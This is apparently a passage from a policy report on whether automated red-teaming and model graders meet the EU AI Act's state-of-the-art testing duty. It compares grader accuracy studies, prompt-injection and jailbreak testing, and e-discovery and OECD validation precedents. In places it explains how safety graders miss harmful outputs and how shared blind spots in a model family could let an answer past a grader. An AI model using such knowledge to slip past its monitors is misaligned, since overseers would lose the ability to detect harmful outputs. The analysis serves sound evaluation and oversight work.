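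*BIABench* (2026) used a newer grader, Sonnet 5, to score AI agents' analyses of biological images on checklists that an expert also scored. The grader passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed, but failed only 7% of those the expert had passed. They agreed on 97% of the 221 most critical items, but the expert had failed only eight of these, and the grader also failed four of the eight. Some of the differences probably arose because the expert could open files that were left out of the grader's selection, which a company can fix without a better model.

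Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on open research problems, and scientists wrote rubrics before seeing any of the papers. Rubric grading matched the scientists in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the direction it was given, and about 69% of the time on scientific quality and impact. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) similarly found strong agreement with experts on yes-or-no grades for short student answers and weaker agreement on finer scales.

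Legal exams show the same contrast. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated legal grading, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task improves a grader's agreement with people more than anything else does. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models sat a Polish exam for a public procurement appeals body. The examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another model also graded the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

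A good rubric helps because it moves much of the expertise from the grader to the person who writes the rubric. If that person knows that a protocol fails without a certain buffer and lists the buffer in the rubric, the grader needs little biology to check for it. But a rubric can only cover what its writer foresees, so a model may score close to zero if it finds a different route to the same harm than the usual one the rubric describes. Graders also do not always follow the rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that they often apply their own interpretation of the criteria instead of the instructions, while their explanations still sound convincing.

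It is unclear whether the newest models can supply the missing judgement. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was weak at distinguishing workable from unworkable approaches in chemistry and biology. Later models may have improved, but a developer who relies on one as a grader should test this ability. The experts could write pairs of protocols that differ in one decisive step and check whether the grader scores them differently.

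Computer security has an advantage because a tester can often run the code and see what happens. When the grader only reads a conversation, the results are mixed. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations for policy violations. Against these labels, three graders had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86%, 66% and 62%. Judging whether the target broke a policy is easier than judging whether its advice would work.

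*ATTCK-R* estimates that the best of the three graders wrongly flags 12% of harmless conversations and misses 15% of violations. It estimates that these mistakes shift the attack success rate by about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula for the reported rate, an error that small requires a true rate between about 35% and 54%, where false alarms and missed violations nearly cancel out. If only 1% of attempts truly succeeded, the same grader would report a rate of almost 13%. The error margin from a study of strong attacks therefore doesn't apply to a release test in which very few attacks work.

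### How far people agree with each other

All of these audits treat human labels as correct, but human raters also disagree with each other. The table shows Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, for pairs of human raters. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about cell biology, used a weighted version that gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
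|---|---|---|
| *Say It Differently* (2025) | Whether an answer was ethical | 0.94 |
| Bin Safi | Which of six labels fits an answer | 0.80 and 0.70 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | Whether an answer was unsafe | 0.69 |
| *OmniVCBench*, rubric for proposals | Overall quality | 0.77 |
| *OmniVCBench*, critique checklist | Overall quality | 0.47 |

The two *OmniVCBench* figures measure agreement on the same kind of answer under different rubrics. Annotators agreed much more after the rubric changed, so low agreement between specialists can be caused by the rubric. A company that gets agreement of 0.47 should try rewriting its rubric before it concludes that the subject is too hard to grade.

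Disagreement between people also limits how well a grader can score. If two experts give different yes-or-no labels to 15% of answers, the grader has to disagree with one of them each time. Its average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 92.5%. If a company reports 98% agreement with experts on such material, it has probably dropped the disputed answers or measured against labels that the experts settled on together.

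*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) shows how much of a sample an agreement rate can leave out. Two raters labelled 240 outputs, chosen to include many on which automatic graders had disagreed. After the raters had settled their differences, 108 outputs still counted as ambiguous or only partly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132, or 78%, but that rate excludes nearly half the sample. A developer could publish two rates, one counting the ambiguous outputs as failures and the other counting them as harmless.

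*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to disclose their graders' qualifications. Its example wording describes a developer who had two outside experts check the questions and dropped the five they disagreed on. Dropping them is reasonable if they were badly written. But if the experts disagreed because the biology is uncertain, dropping them removes some of the test's hardest cases and makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

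A published false negative rate can understate the share of violations a grader misses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a rate of 9.6% for its grader, measured against two safety experts. That figure is 26 missed violations divided by all 270 outputs. The paper's other numbers imply that about 195 outputs were real violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them.

The fairest test compares the grader with an expert in the same way as it compares the experts with each other. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, two oncology fellows and GPT-5 separately applied 424 criteria to answers to 40 questions, and the researchers calculated agreement between every pair of the three raters. In *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests models on laboratory protocols, the experts did not know which model had written an answer or what score the grader had given it, so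 neither could influence them.

### Errors that graders share

Adding graders helps only if they catch failures the others miss. If three graders each miss 30% of failures, all three will miss the same failure 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all miss the same ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders tended to make the same errors. They were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of those that every other grader had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been about the same in both groups. On some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote among GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok 4.1 matched their referee on 88% of answers, slightly less than Grok alone.

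More recent models can share errors too. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) found that the success rate was 25 percentage points higher when GPT-5 graded the answers than when humans did, and 15 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The model graders nevertheless agreed closely with one another. The sample had only 20 answers, so 25 points is a difference of five answers, but the result still shows why a company should not offer agreement between graders as proof that they are right.

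Language models sometimes rate their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs, and Dev and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of graders. In a safety test, it could make harm ratings either too low or too high. A grader might rate an answer from its own model family as more acceptable and pass it, or as more competent and therefore more harmful.

*Say It Differently* used GPT-4.1 as its main grader because Qwen models were among the targets, even though Qwen 2.5 72B agreed better with two human experts. Neither that paper nor Dev and colleagues measured the size of self-preference in such tests. A developer could do so by having experts label outputs from its own model and a competitor's, then comparing the grader's recall on the two. The measurement matters most when one company's models serve as attacker, target and grader, because an answer that exploits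 a blind spot shared by the whole family could also get past the grader.

### The case for model graders

Most of the bad results above come from small models, old classifiers or vague questions, all of which a developer can avoid. In Bin Safi's comparison, the graders that missed nearly everything had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the more capable graders came much closer to the human estimate.

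Graders do best when they judge whether something visibly happened. *SynChain* (2026) tested a model grader on 100 runs in which someone had attacked an AI agent. People who didn't know the grader's verdicts read the logs and files, and they agreed with it on 96 runs. The other four were false alarms, so the grader missed no successful attack. The reported kappa of 0.911 implies that the sample contained about 32 or about 64 successful attacks, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 9% or 5%, respectively. Either rate would be much lower than that of most of the graders that only read chat answers.

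Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's scores with the expert's on a task in which AI agents tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. Under the rubric, an agent could earn up to six points depending on how far it got. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 4% of the scale, a third of its error on the written biology answers.

Graders can also be more consistent than their critics suggest. In *scBench-Long* (2026), four models scored AI agents' work on long biology tasks, using a rubric made for each task. The correlation between any two graders' scores was at least 0.87 and averaged 0.90. Changing the grader altered the score for a piece of work about as much as keeping the grader and having the agent repeat the task would. Graders that shared the same errors would also agree, so this is not evidence of accuracy. But a consistent grader is easier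 to calibrate, because a company that measures the grader's errors once can expect them to stay similar on similar outputs. *SoK* warns that graders can drift between runs, so the company should fix the model version and repeat some of the grading.

The realistic alternative to a model grader is usually to have people read a small sample, or to use readers without specialist knowledge, rather than have a panel of virologists read 200,000 answers. The research assistants in the RAND study did no better than GPT-4.1. Human readers also get tired and can be misled by an apologetic opening, as one of Gao's annotators was. A model grader with known errors may well be better than human graders whose errors haven't been measured.

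Experts and graders can also divide the work. Deng and colleagues had a model grade answers repeatedly and set aside those on which its grades did not reach a consensus, trading coverage for accuracy on the rest. In *BIABench*, the grader left 20% of the items undecided, and the expert settled most of them. If the company in the weekend test ran its grader several times and the verdicts conflicted on 1% of answers, its experts would have 2,000 answers to read. They would still need to check a random sample of the answers that the grader passed every time, because repeated runs don't reveal a mistake that the grader makes on each run.

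## Whether the two methods meet a state-of-the-art duty

Suppose the company with the weekend test tells the official that it has complied with Article 55. It argues that it uses attacker models and model graders, as leading developers do, that these methods work in practice, and that the law requires nothing more than methods of that kind.

### The argument for compliance

Leading developers use both methods, but OpenAI and Anthropic also use human testers. Their practice therefore supports a mixed programme, and a company that ran only an automated attacker and a model grader has done less than the companies it cites. "Automated red-teaming" also covers very different tools, from a script that replays stock jailbreaks to a trained attacker like GPT-Red. The script's results are poor evidence about the best current models.

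The methods work for finding failures. If an attacker model gets the tax document out of the mailbox, the developer can replay the attack to confirm it, and it doesn't matter how often the attacker failed elsewhere. Using the methods to justify releasing a model is harder. A developer whose attacker found almost nothing needs to know how much the attacker and the grader miss, and few developers have published that.

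The Code adds several requirements for its signatories, so the claim that the law requires nothing more is wrong for them. It is more plausible for a company that did not sign and is bound only by the Act's undefined phrase. But even the lenient reading in the guide to the Machinery Directive calls for the most *effective* means generally available, and a company can't show that its tools are effective by showing that many others use them.

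*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes a more careful case for automation, arguing that without repeatable adversarial testing, a developer will struggle to meet the Act's expectations about evidence. This is a reason to think automated attacks are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are enough. The review also describes the file that well-prepared teams compile for each system, with threat models, red-team plans, records of fixes and monitoring results, and the weekend test would supply only a small part of that file.

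### Lighter-touch tests and full assessments

The Code has two tiers of model testing. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves, such as a date or an amount of training compute. The Code gives "automated evaluations" as an example of these tests, which "need not adhere to Appendix 3", where the rules on rigour are set out. Before release, signatories must also carry out a full assessment that follows Appendix 3.

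An automated test may count towards the full assessment if it meets Appendix 3. The methods that Measure 3.2 lists for that assessment include benchmarks and question-and-answer sets, which developers usually score automatically. The example therefore does not show that automated tests are always limited to lighter-touch evaluations. The weekend test easily qualifies as a lighter-touch evaluation, but it looks doubtful as a full one because the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for preparing, running and analysing most evaluations.

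Wrong results from lighter-touch tests can still do damage. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reads Measure 1.2 as requiring more extensive evaluation depending on the results of lighter tests. If a company sends an update to its experts only when the reported success rate passes a limit, a grader with low recall, like Grader B in the earlier example, could keep a dangerous update from reaching them.

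Automated scores can also reduce a signatory's duties. Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, a new model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks. The signatory may then skip independent external evaluation. If a grader recognises the new model's dangerous answers less often than the old model's, the new model will wrongly seem safer. Signatories must leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors, but they can't choose a sensible one without measuring the grader's errors on both models.

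### Open-ended testing

For the full assessment, Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours and the limits of the model's abilities. The comparisons between human and AI attackers provide little evidence about open-ended testing, because their organisers fixed the goals in advance.

A developer can tell an attacker model to explore without a goal, but someone still has to notice when it has found something. A grader asked only whether an answer would help to make a weapon will pass a conversation in which the model talks a user out of reporting a safety fault. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, warns of a related problem. Once evaluators decide to automate scoring, they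 may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

A general model with instructions to report anything odd might do better. But the audits measured how well graders applied a given question or rubric, not how many unexpected problems they caught. For now, a signatory would be wise to have people read a good number of transcripts. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) gives a modest example. The alliance, an American civil rights group, tested how language models recommend houses to buyers and scored the answers automatically. Its staff then read the raw data and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the scoring had missed.

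Measure 3.2 also covers every "modality" relevant to the risk, such as text, images or sound. An attacker that only writes text is therefore not enough for a model that also accepts images.

### What rigour requires

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. The glossary's examples of how to show this don't mention model graders, but several apply to them, such as large enough samples and detailed inspection of outputs. A company that reports the raw failure rate despite knowing that its grader misses 70% of failures has not been as accurate as possible, and one that never measured its grader's errors can't show that it has been.

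Signatories must tell the AI Office how they scored each evaluation and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five answers from the weekend test's 200,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of the 40 flagged ones. However, the AI Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples. To check the grader without relying on the company's word, the official could request 3,000 of the answers it passed and have her own experts read them. Finding no failures would suggest that at most about 0.1% of the passed answers, or 200, are harmful.

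External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory can show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how diverse it is. A test in which the attacker tries one trick in a thousand near-identical mailboxes lacks diversity, whatever the attacker's success rate. For a grader, external validity depends on whether the error rates from the validation sample still hold for the new model's answers.

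An adaptive attack search may reach a different result when it starts again with different random choices, as Nasr and colleagues found. Replaying stored attacks reproduces the score but not the search, so a company should run several searches and report how much the results vary. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, recommends that evaluators treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The researchers analysed more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models and found that agents frequently got different results on the same task under identical conditions.

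NFHA noted that a model-graded evaluation breaks if the provider retires the model used as the grader. Automated tests are still easier to reproduce than human ones, because a company can record everything a human tester types but can't erase what she learned from this year's model before she attacks next year's.

### Matching the people who would misuse the model

Elicitation is technical work to bring out everything a model can do. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques for this and at least match the abilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. They must also match how people will use the model, including the tools it will have.

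How strong an attacker model must be therefore depends on the adversary. If a criminal group could plausibly run an adaptive attacker for a month, a weekend of stock jailbreaks is too weak a test, however many attempts it includes. But signatories write their own risk scenarios, so a company can make the test easier by considering only unskilled attackers. The glossary is more specific about the theft of model weights, where it describes non-state attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Signatories don't have to use that description for misuse, but the official could fairly ask why they assume much less capable attackers for jailbreaking than for theft.

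Testers can learn what a model can do by questioning a version without safeguards, so they do not always need an attacker for this. The attacker matters more under Appendix 3.3, which covers whether the safeguards hold under attack. The more the decision to release relies on the safeguards, the further this testing must go. A model that could explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and is stopped only by its refusal training, needs much heavier testing than one that lacks the information. Signatories must also consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. Automation has a clear advantage here because a developer can run the attacker again every week as new jailbreaks spread.

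Recital (a) allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Red-teaming that finds no successful attacks can't do that, because at best it puts an upper bound on the success rate. The exception is realistic only for models that lack the dangerous ability, which a developer can show by testing a version without safeguards. The grader still needs high recall in that test, because if it misses workable answers, the model could wrongly appear to lack the ability.

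Recital (f) gives more support to automation. If providers can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient means, their methods should count as advancing the state of the art. A company that wants to rely on this recital must demonstrate this itself.

### Standardised methods at the forefront

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) matches parts of an evaluation to their legal basis, but splits the Act's phrase "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" in two. It puts "standardized protocols and tools" under governance and "state-of-the-art testing" under robustness, though both come from the same sentence of Article 55.

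For attacks, the two halves are in tension. If every provider used the same published set of attacks, developers would soon train their models to resist it, and a good score would mean little. A standard could instead fix the conditions of the test, such as what the attacker may see, how many attempts it gets, what counts as a success and how many outputs people must label. The attacker could then change as often as necessary. Graders can be standardised more than attacks. The network recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models in a comparison, so that differences in scores reflect the outputs rather than the grading. But if every developer used the same grader, they would all miss the same failures.

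Existing guidance covers only part of this question, because it is voluntary and concerns benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have followed, and the international network still cited the draft in July. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that, according to the draft, automated benchmarks are most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful for subjective or changing ones. Checking whether a file left a mailbox is structured and verifiable, but judging whether chemistry advice is dangerous is hard to verify, and the task changes as attackers change their tactics.

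The network's document is more specific about graders. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced its completion on 23 July. Under this guidance, evaluators should validate a grader against human judgements on a representative sample, check it for bias and keep records of its verdicts. They may also combine several graders or rubrics. The network thinks automated evaluations complement manual methods in many cases and are especially useful as a first screen alongside periodic human review. The EU is a member of the network, so the AI Office has good reason to take this advice seriously.

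When failures are rare, however, a representative sample contains too few of them to measure recall, so a company that followed this advice would still need to add harmful examples.

The network explicitly excludes red-team testing, even automated kinds such as refusal testing. It also excludes tests of AI agents and assessments that need specialist knowledge. Together, these exclusions cover prompt injection, jailbreaks and dangerous biology.

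NIST's other recent work does not provide a standard method for automated attacks that a provider could simply follow. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Hamin and colleagues (2026) drafted a taxonomy of attacks and a shared vocabulary, intended as a basis for later standards. The TEVV-Athlon framework that NIST (2026) announced in August is a general scheme for assessing AI systems. The latest draft, which accompanies NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, or how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

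### An attacker that outsiders cannot examine

Without such a standard, the AI Office needs another way to decide which methods qualify. Eder and colleagues proposed their three criteria of availability, proportionality and verifiability in April 2026. An in-house attacker like GPT-Red is hard to assess against these criteria because publishing it would give criminals a powerful tool.

Secrecy alone does not make GPT-Red unavailable. A method is available if providers can feasibly adopt it, and The Future Society explains that partial disclosure may be enough where full disclosure would create a security risk. OpenAI has described how it trained GPT-Red, so another large developer could build something similar, though a smaller one might not be able to afford the computing power. The official should therefore not fault the company with the weekend test for lacking GPT-Red, but she could fault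 it for using nothing better than a list of old jailbreaks.

Proportionality requires a measure to offer the best available balance of effectiveness and burden. GPT-Red is expensive to train, and an ordinary model given enough tries matched it on easy data-theft tasks, but not on harder ones. For a product with little access to private data, the ordinary model may be the better choice. According to The Future Society, uncertain or elevated risks can justify more demanding measures even at a higher cost. That would favour GPT-Red for an agent that handles people's money or email.

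The main difficulty is verifiability. Eder and colleagues require that claims be open to independent scrutiny. If a developer reports that its attacker broke the model, it can share the attack for anyone with access to the model to try. But if it reports that the attacker failed, which is the result developers most want to report before a release, outsiders can't tell whether the model is strong or the attacker is weak.

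The developer could let outsiders test the attacker without releasing it. An independent evaluator could prepare 30 models, each with a different hidden weakness, and have the developer run its attacker on them. If the attacker found all 30, it would probably miss fewer than about 10% of such weaknesses, by the same 3/n rule. The test would not cover weaknesses that nobody thought to plant, but it would be far better evidence than the developer's assurance. The AI Office could also examine the attacker in confidence. The Code accepts secure release of data and code to the Office as one way to show reproducibility, and The Future Society recommends secure channels for submitting such evidence.

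### Three uses, three answers

Where each method falls on the legal scale depends on its use, because the evidence for it varies from use to use. The table assumes an adaptive attacker at least as strong as the likely adversary.

| Use | On the German scale | Under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with a checkable outcome | State of the art | Meets the definition, and can meet Appendix 3 if the attacks are varied |
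| Refusal of harmful requests | State of the art if the developer has validated the grader | Meets the definition, but Appendix 3 depends on that validation |
| Expert biological content | State of science and technology | Arguably at the forefront, but too weakly proven to meet Appendix 3 alone |

The case is strongest for prompt injection. A program can check whether the document left the mailbox, so the result doesn't depend on model grading. GPT-Red has also worked on a live system, not only in simulations. On the German scale, good results at one or two comparable plants can be enough, and this evidence is close to that. The program's checks can be wrong, as when one mistook Chinese text for pictograms, so someone should still read the apparent successes.

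AI attackers are well proven for testing refusals, since they have repeatedly drawn harmful answers from well-defended models. Model-graded scoring is the weaker method. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked a safety grader against a human annotator on 200 answers from two small models, and the two agreed on 80%. In an earlier check, before the annotator had trained on the rubric, agreement was 74%, precision was 82% and recall was 70%.

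The earlier figures imply a specificity of about 0.80. If the grader had the same error rates in a release test where 1% of attacks succeed, only about one in 30 of its flags would be correct. It would probably do better on plain refusals, but the developer can only find out by labelling its own outputs.

Neither automated red-teaming nor model-graded scoring has been proven in expert biology. The direct comparison of human and AI attackers is from 2024 and included no biologists among the humans. The best evidence for graders comes from answers by a weak model, whose errors were probably easy to spot. A biological grader therefore resembles the ultrasonic scanner when it was still in the university laboratory. The results are promising, and a developer bound by the highest level of the scale could not ignore them. The grader could also meet the Code's definition, which covers the forefront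 of research, but a developer that relied on it alone would struggle to show internal validity. The case for mixed tools such as ARES is stronger, because an expert chooses the topic and can intervene at any point.

### Why wide use is not enough

If most providers used the same kind of grader for refusals, a company could cite that as evidence that the method is accepted. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reports that evaluators rarely measure the reliability of their graders systematically or publish it with their results. When they do compare a grader with people, they often use a small sample. That gives little assurance that the grader stays reliable when an answer's length, wording or layout changes. Widespread use would therefore give the method the acceptance that the lowest level of the German scale requires, but not the proof that every level requires.

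Wide use is some evidence that a tool works, because companies tend to drop tools that fail, but only if they find out about the failures. When a grader misses a prompt injection, a user may notice that her assistant has emailed a stranger. When it misses a working recipe for a toxin, the person who received the recipe has good reason to keep quiet, and the developer may use the grader for years without learning of the mistake. If such failures stay hidden, use by twenty companies is no better evidence than use by one, particularly if each adopted the grader because the others had.

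*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of replacing human ratings with a model's grades on the basis of an agreement score between the two. It proposes that a model grade every output while people rate a subsample. The evaluator sets in advance the probability that a person will rate each output, so the final estimate does not depend on the model grading accurately.

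In the weekend test, experts could read all 40 flagged answers and a random 1% of the passed ones, about 2,000. Suppose they confirm 30 of the flags and find one failure among the passed answers. Each passed answer they read stands for 100, so the estimated number of failures is

30 + 1 × 100 = 130,

more than three times the number of flags. The estimate is rough, since one failure in the sample is compatible with anywhere from about 3 to 560 missed failures in total. But the company would know that it had a problem, which the agreement figure would have hidden. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also recommends spending more human ratings on the kinds of output where the grader's verdict is a poor guide to the human one. In a safety test, these might well be the biological answers.

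### Developers who use only people

A developer can also fail to meet the duty by avoiding automation. Suppose a company distrusts model graders and instead employs ten skilled red-teamers who read every answer themselves. They may judge each answer very well, but they can make only a limited number of attempts. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, a team that makes 500 independent attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it fail. A criminal with a program that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

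This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of misuse actors. Free tools such as Garak already let anyone send stock attacks in bulk, and an ordinary language model can rewrite a failed attack and try again. If the risk scenario includes an attacker who could use these methods, a test without automated attacks does not meet the requirement. Prompt injection scenarios will nearly always include one, since an attacker can practise on a copy of the assistant before sending the real email.

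A human-only programme also fits badly with the continuous assessment in Measure 1.2. The ten red-teamers would have to start again after every significant update, and would probably still be testing one version when the next came out. A company that had not signed the Code would face a similar objection under the machinery guide's reading, because useful attack tools are free or cheap and it would struggle to argue that they were unavailable at a reasonable cost.

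The objection is weaker where the number of attempts matters less. A disgruntled biologist with one well-chosen question could be more dangerous than a program with 10,000 crude ones, and a team of virologists may be the best people to test for that threat. But the biologist can also ask a chatbot to help word his question, so the virologists should have the same help when they test.

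## How courts and regulators have accepted substitutes for established expert methods

Courts and chemical regulators have had to decide when a cheaper method may replace an established one. Courts have let software sort documents that lawyers used to read one by one, and regulators have accepted laboratory tests in place of animal tests. Their decisions show what a developer might have to prove before AI attackers and graders could replace human experts.

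### Software against human reviewers

In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Lawyers traditionally found them by reading everything that might qualify. In technology-assisted review, people read and label a small part of the collection, and software uses those labels to sort the rest.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared software-assisted review with manual review on 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The data came from a research exercise in which two teams used software to answer five mock requests for documents. Law students and professional document reviewers labelled a sample for each request by hand, and Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how well manual review would have done on the whole collection. Senior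 lawyers settled the labels that the teams disputed. Recall and precision here measure success at finding relevant documents rather than harmful outputs.

| Subject of the request | Recall, software | Recall, people | Precision, software | Precision, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
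| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and betting on it | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The gain in average precision was statistically significant, but the gain in average recall was not. The safest reading is that the software teams found about as many relevant documents as the human reviewers and returned far fewer irrelevant ones. The software teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average.

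Grossman and Cormack then looked at 211 relevant documents that the human reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be debatable. In one of the plain mistakes, a professional reviewer looking for evidence of document destruction had passed over an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 am.

The study has a selection effect. From the eleven teams in the exercise, Grossman and Cormack picked the two most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. The results therefore show what good software can do when skilled people use it, and a law firm that buys an average product might do worse. People also remained heavily involved. On Cormack's team, someone read every document before the team submitted it.

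### Why judges approved the software

The first American court approval came a year later, in a sex discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, allowed MSL to use software on more than three million emails. Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave five reasons: the parties had agreed to use such software, there were too many emails to read, the software was better than the available alternatives, it was cost-effective, and MSL's process was transparent. (The plaintiffs still objected to how MSL planned to use it.)

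Peck called it a myth that manual review is the gold standard, citing Grossman and Cormack among others. He also held that the rules of procedure do not require perfection, so the software only had to compare well with what lawyers could realistically do. When the plaintiffs appealed, the district judge upheld the ruling and noted that manual review is itself prone to error and inconsistency.

Peck gave cost some weight in MSL's favour, but he refused to approve its proposed limit in advance. MSL had proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each, or $200,000 in total. That limit would be unacceptable if it left out many highly relevant documents, and nobody could know whether it did until the software had run.

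In the English case *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, Matthews (2016) approved similar software for reviewing about 3.1 million files. Reading them all would have cost several million pounds, while the software would cost about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees, in a dispute over tens of millions. Matthews found no evidence that the software was less accurate than human review, and some evidence that it was more accurate. He also expected it to apply one senior lawyer's judgement more consistently than dozens or hundreds of junior reviewers would. The trial was 16 months away, which left time to try another method if the software failed.

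The parties in that case had agreed to the software, but courts can approve it without both sides' consent. Matthews quotes a 2015 Irish ruling, *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v Quinn*, that approved such software over the other side's opposition. The judge reasoned that even if the software was only as good as manual review, it would save time and money, but he required each stage to be open to independent verification. According to Mondaq's *Acceptance of Predictive Coding in the UK Continues to Grow*, an English court also overrode one party's objection in May 2016.

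These rulings rested on less evidence than the number of courts suggests. The Irish judge cited Grossman and Cormack's article, then cited average figures from the same article as "a further study". Matthews relied on the evidence in the American and Irish cases. So three courts relied largely on one comparison of two selected teams. That was probably enough for a decision that a judge could revisit in a few months.

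### The random sample of discarded documents

Under the protocol in the New York case, MSL's lawyers would train the software in up to seven rounds, checking at least 500 of its suggestions each time. They would then read a random sample of 2,399 of the documents the software had discarded as irrelevant. MSL had to show the plaintiffs this sample, except for legally privileged documents, and the plaintiffs could object before the final review.

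The sample gives an estimate of how much the software missed. If 24 of the 2,399 documents turned out to be relevant (1%), the estimate would be about 30,000 relevant documents among the three million discards. Even if none were relevant, by the 3/n rule up to about 0.125% of the discards, or roughly 3,700 documents, could still be relevant.

How much 3,700 missed documents would matter depends on how many relevant documents the software found. If it found 40,000, its recall is at least about 92%. If it found only 1,000, its recall could be as low as 21%, even with the same clean sample. A sample large enough for a common kind of document can therefore be far too small for a rare one.

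The plaintiffs complained that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the sample could contain. Peck thought it too early to set one, because the number of documents mattered less than their content. A single highly relevant document might force MSL to retrain the software or search in another way, while several that repeated known facts might not matter.

To guard against bias, the English protocol also had reviewers check samples without seeing the software's decisions. A senior reviewer then examined each disagreement, and if the first reviewer was right, the software learned from the correction. The lawyers would repeat this until the disagreement rate fell within an agreed tolerance.

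### Replacing tests on animals

Chemical regulators demand more evidence before they accept a new method. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) contains the main international rules for new ways of testing whether chemicals are hazardous, such as tests on cultured human skin that identify corrosive chemicals without using live animals. Separate OECD guidance covers the particular problems of computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure.

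A developer has to show that the method is reliable, meaning it gives reproducible results within one laboratory, between laboratories and over time. Three or four laboratories are often enough to check this. The OECD insists on outside laboratories because tests that work well for their inventors have sometimes done worse in other laboratories.

The method must also be relevant, meaning that it correctly measures or predicts the biological effect of concern. To check this, laboratories test reference chemicals with known effects, ranging from strongly harmful to harmless. The samples are normally coded so that staff don't know which result to expect. A perfectly reliable test could still fail this check, for instance if all four laboratories used it and found the same harmful chemical to be safe.

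Finally, the developer must define the method's range of use, meaning the classes of chemicals and the kinds of response for which it works. The OECD gives the example of a test that can identify active substances but not inactive ones. A negative result from such a test does not show that the substance is safe.

A replacement test must also offer some advantage, such as lower cost or less animal suffering. But the developer must show that it "meets or exceeds the performance" of the test it replaces. The resulting data should provide a comparable or better level of protection for people or the environment. A test that misses more toxic chemicals than the animal test therefore fails, even if it costs much less.

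The protocol should be public, and reviewers must have access to all the supporting data. Secret or patented methods are a problem for the OECD, which will not adopt a guideline that requires one company's unique equipment. It can instead publish a general description of the method with performance standards, including a list of reference chemicals and the accuracy a test must reach on them. Anyone with a similar test can then try to meet those standards. A skin test was validated faster this way.

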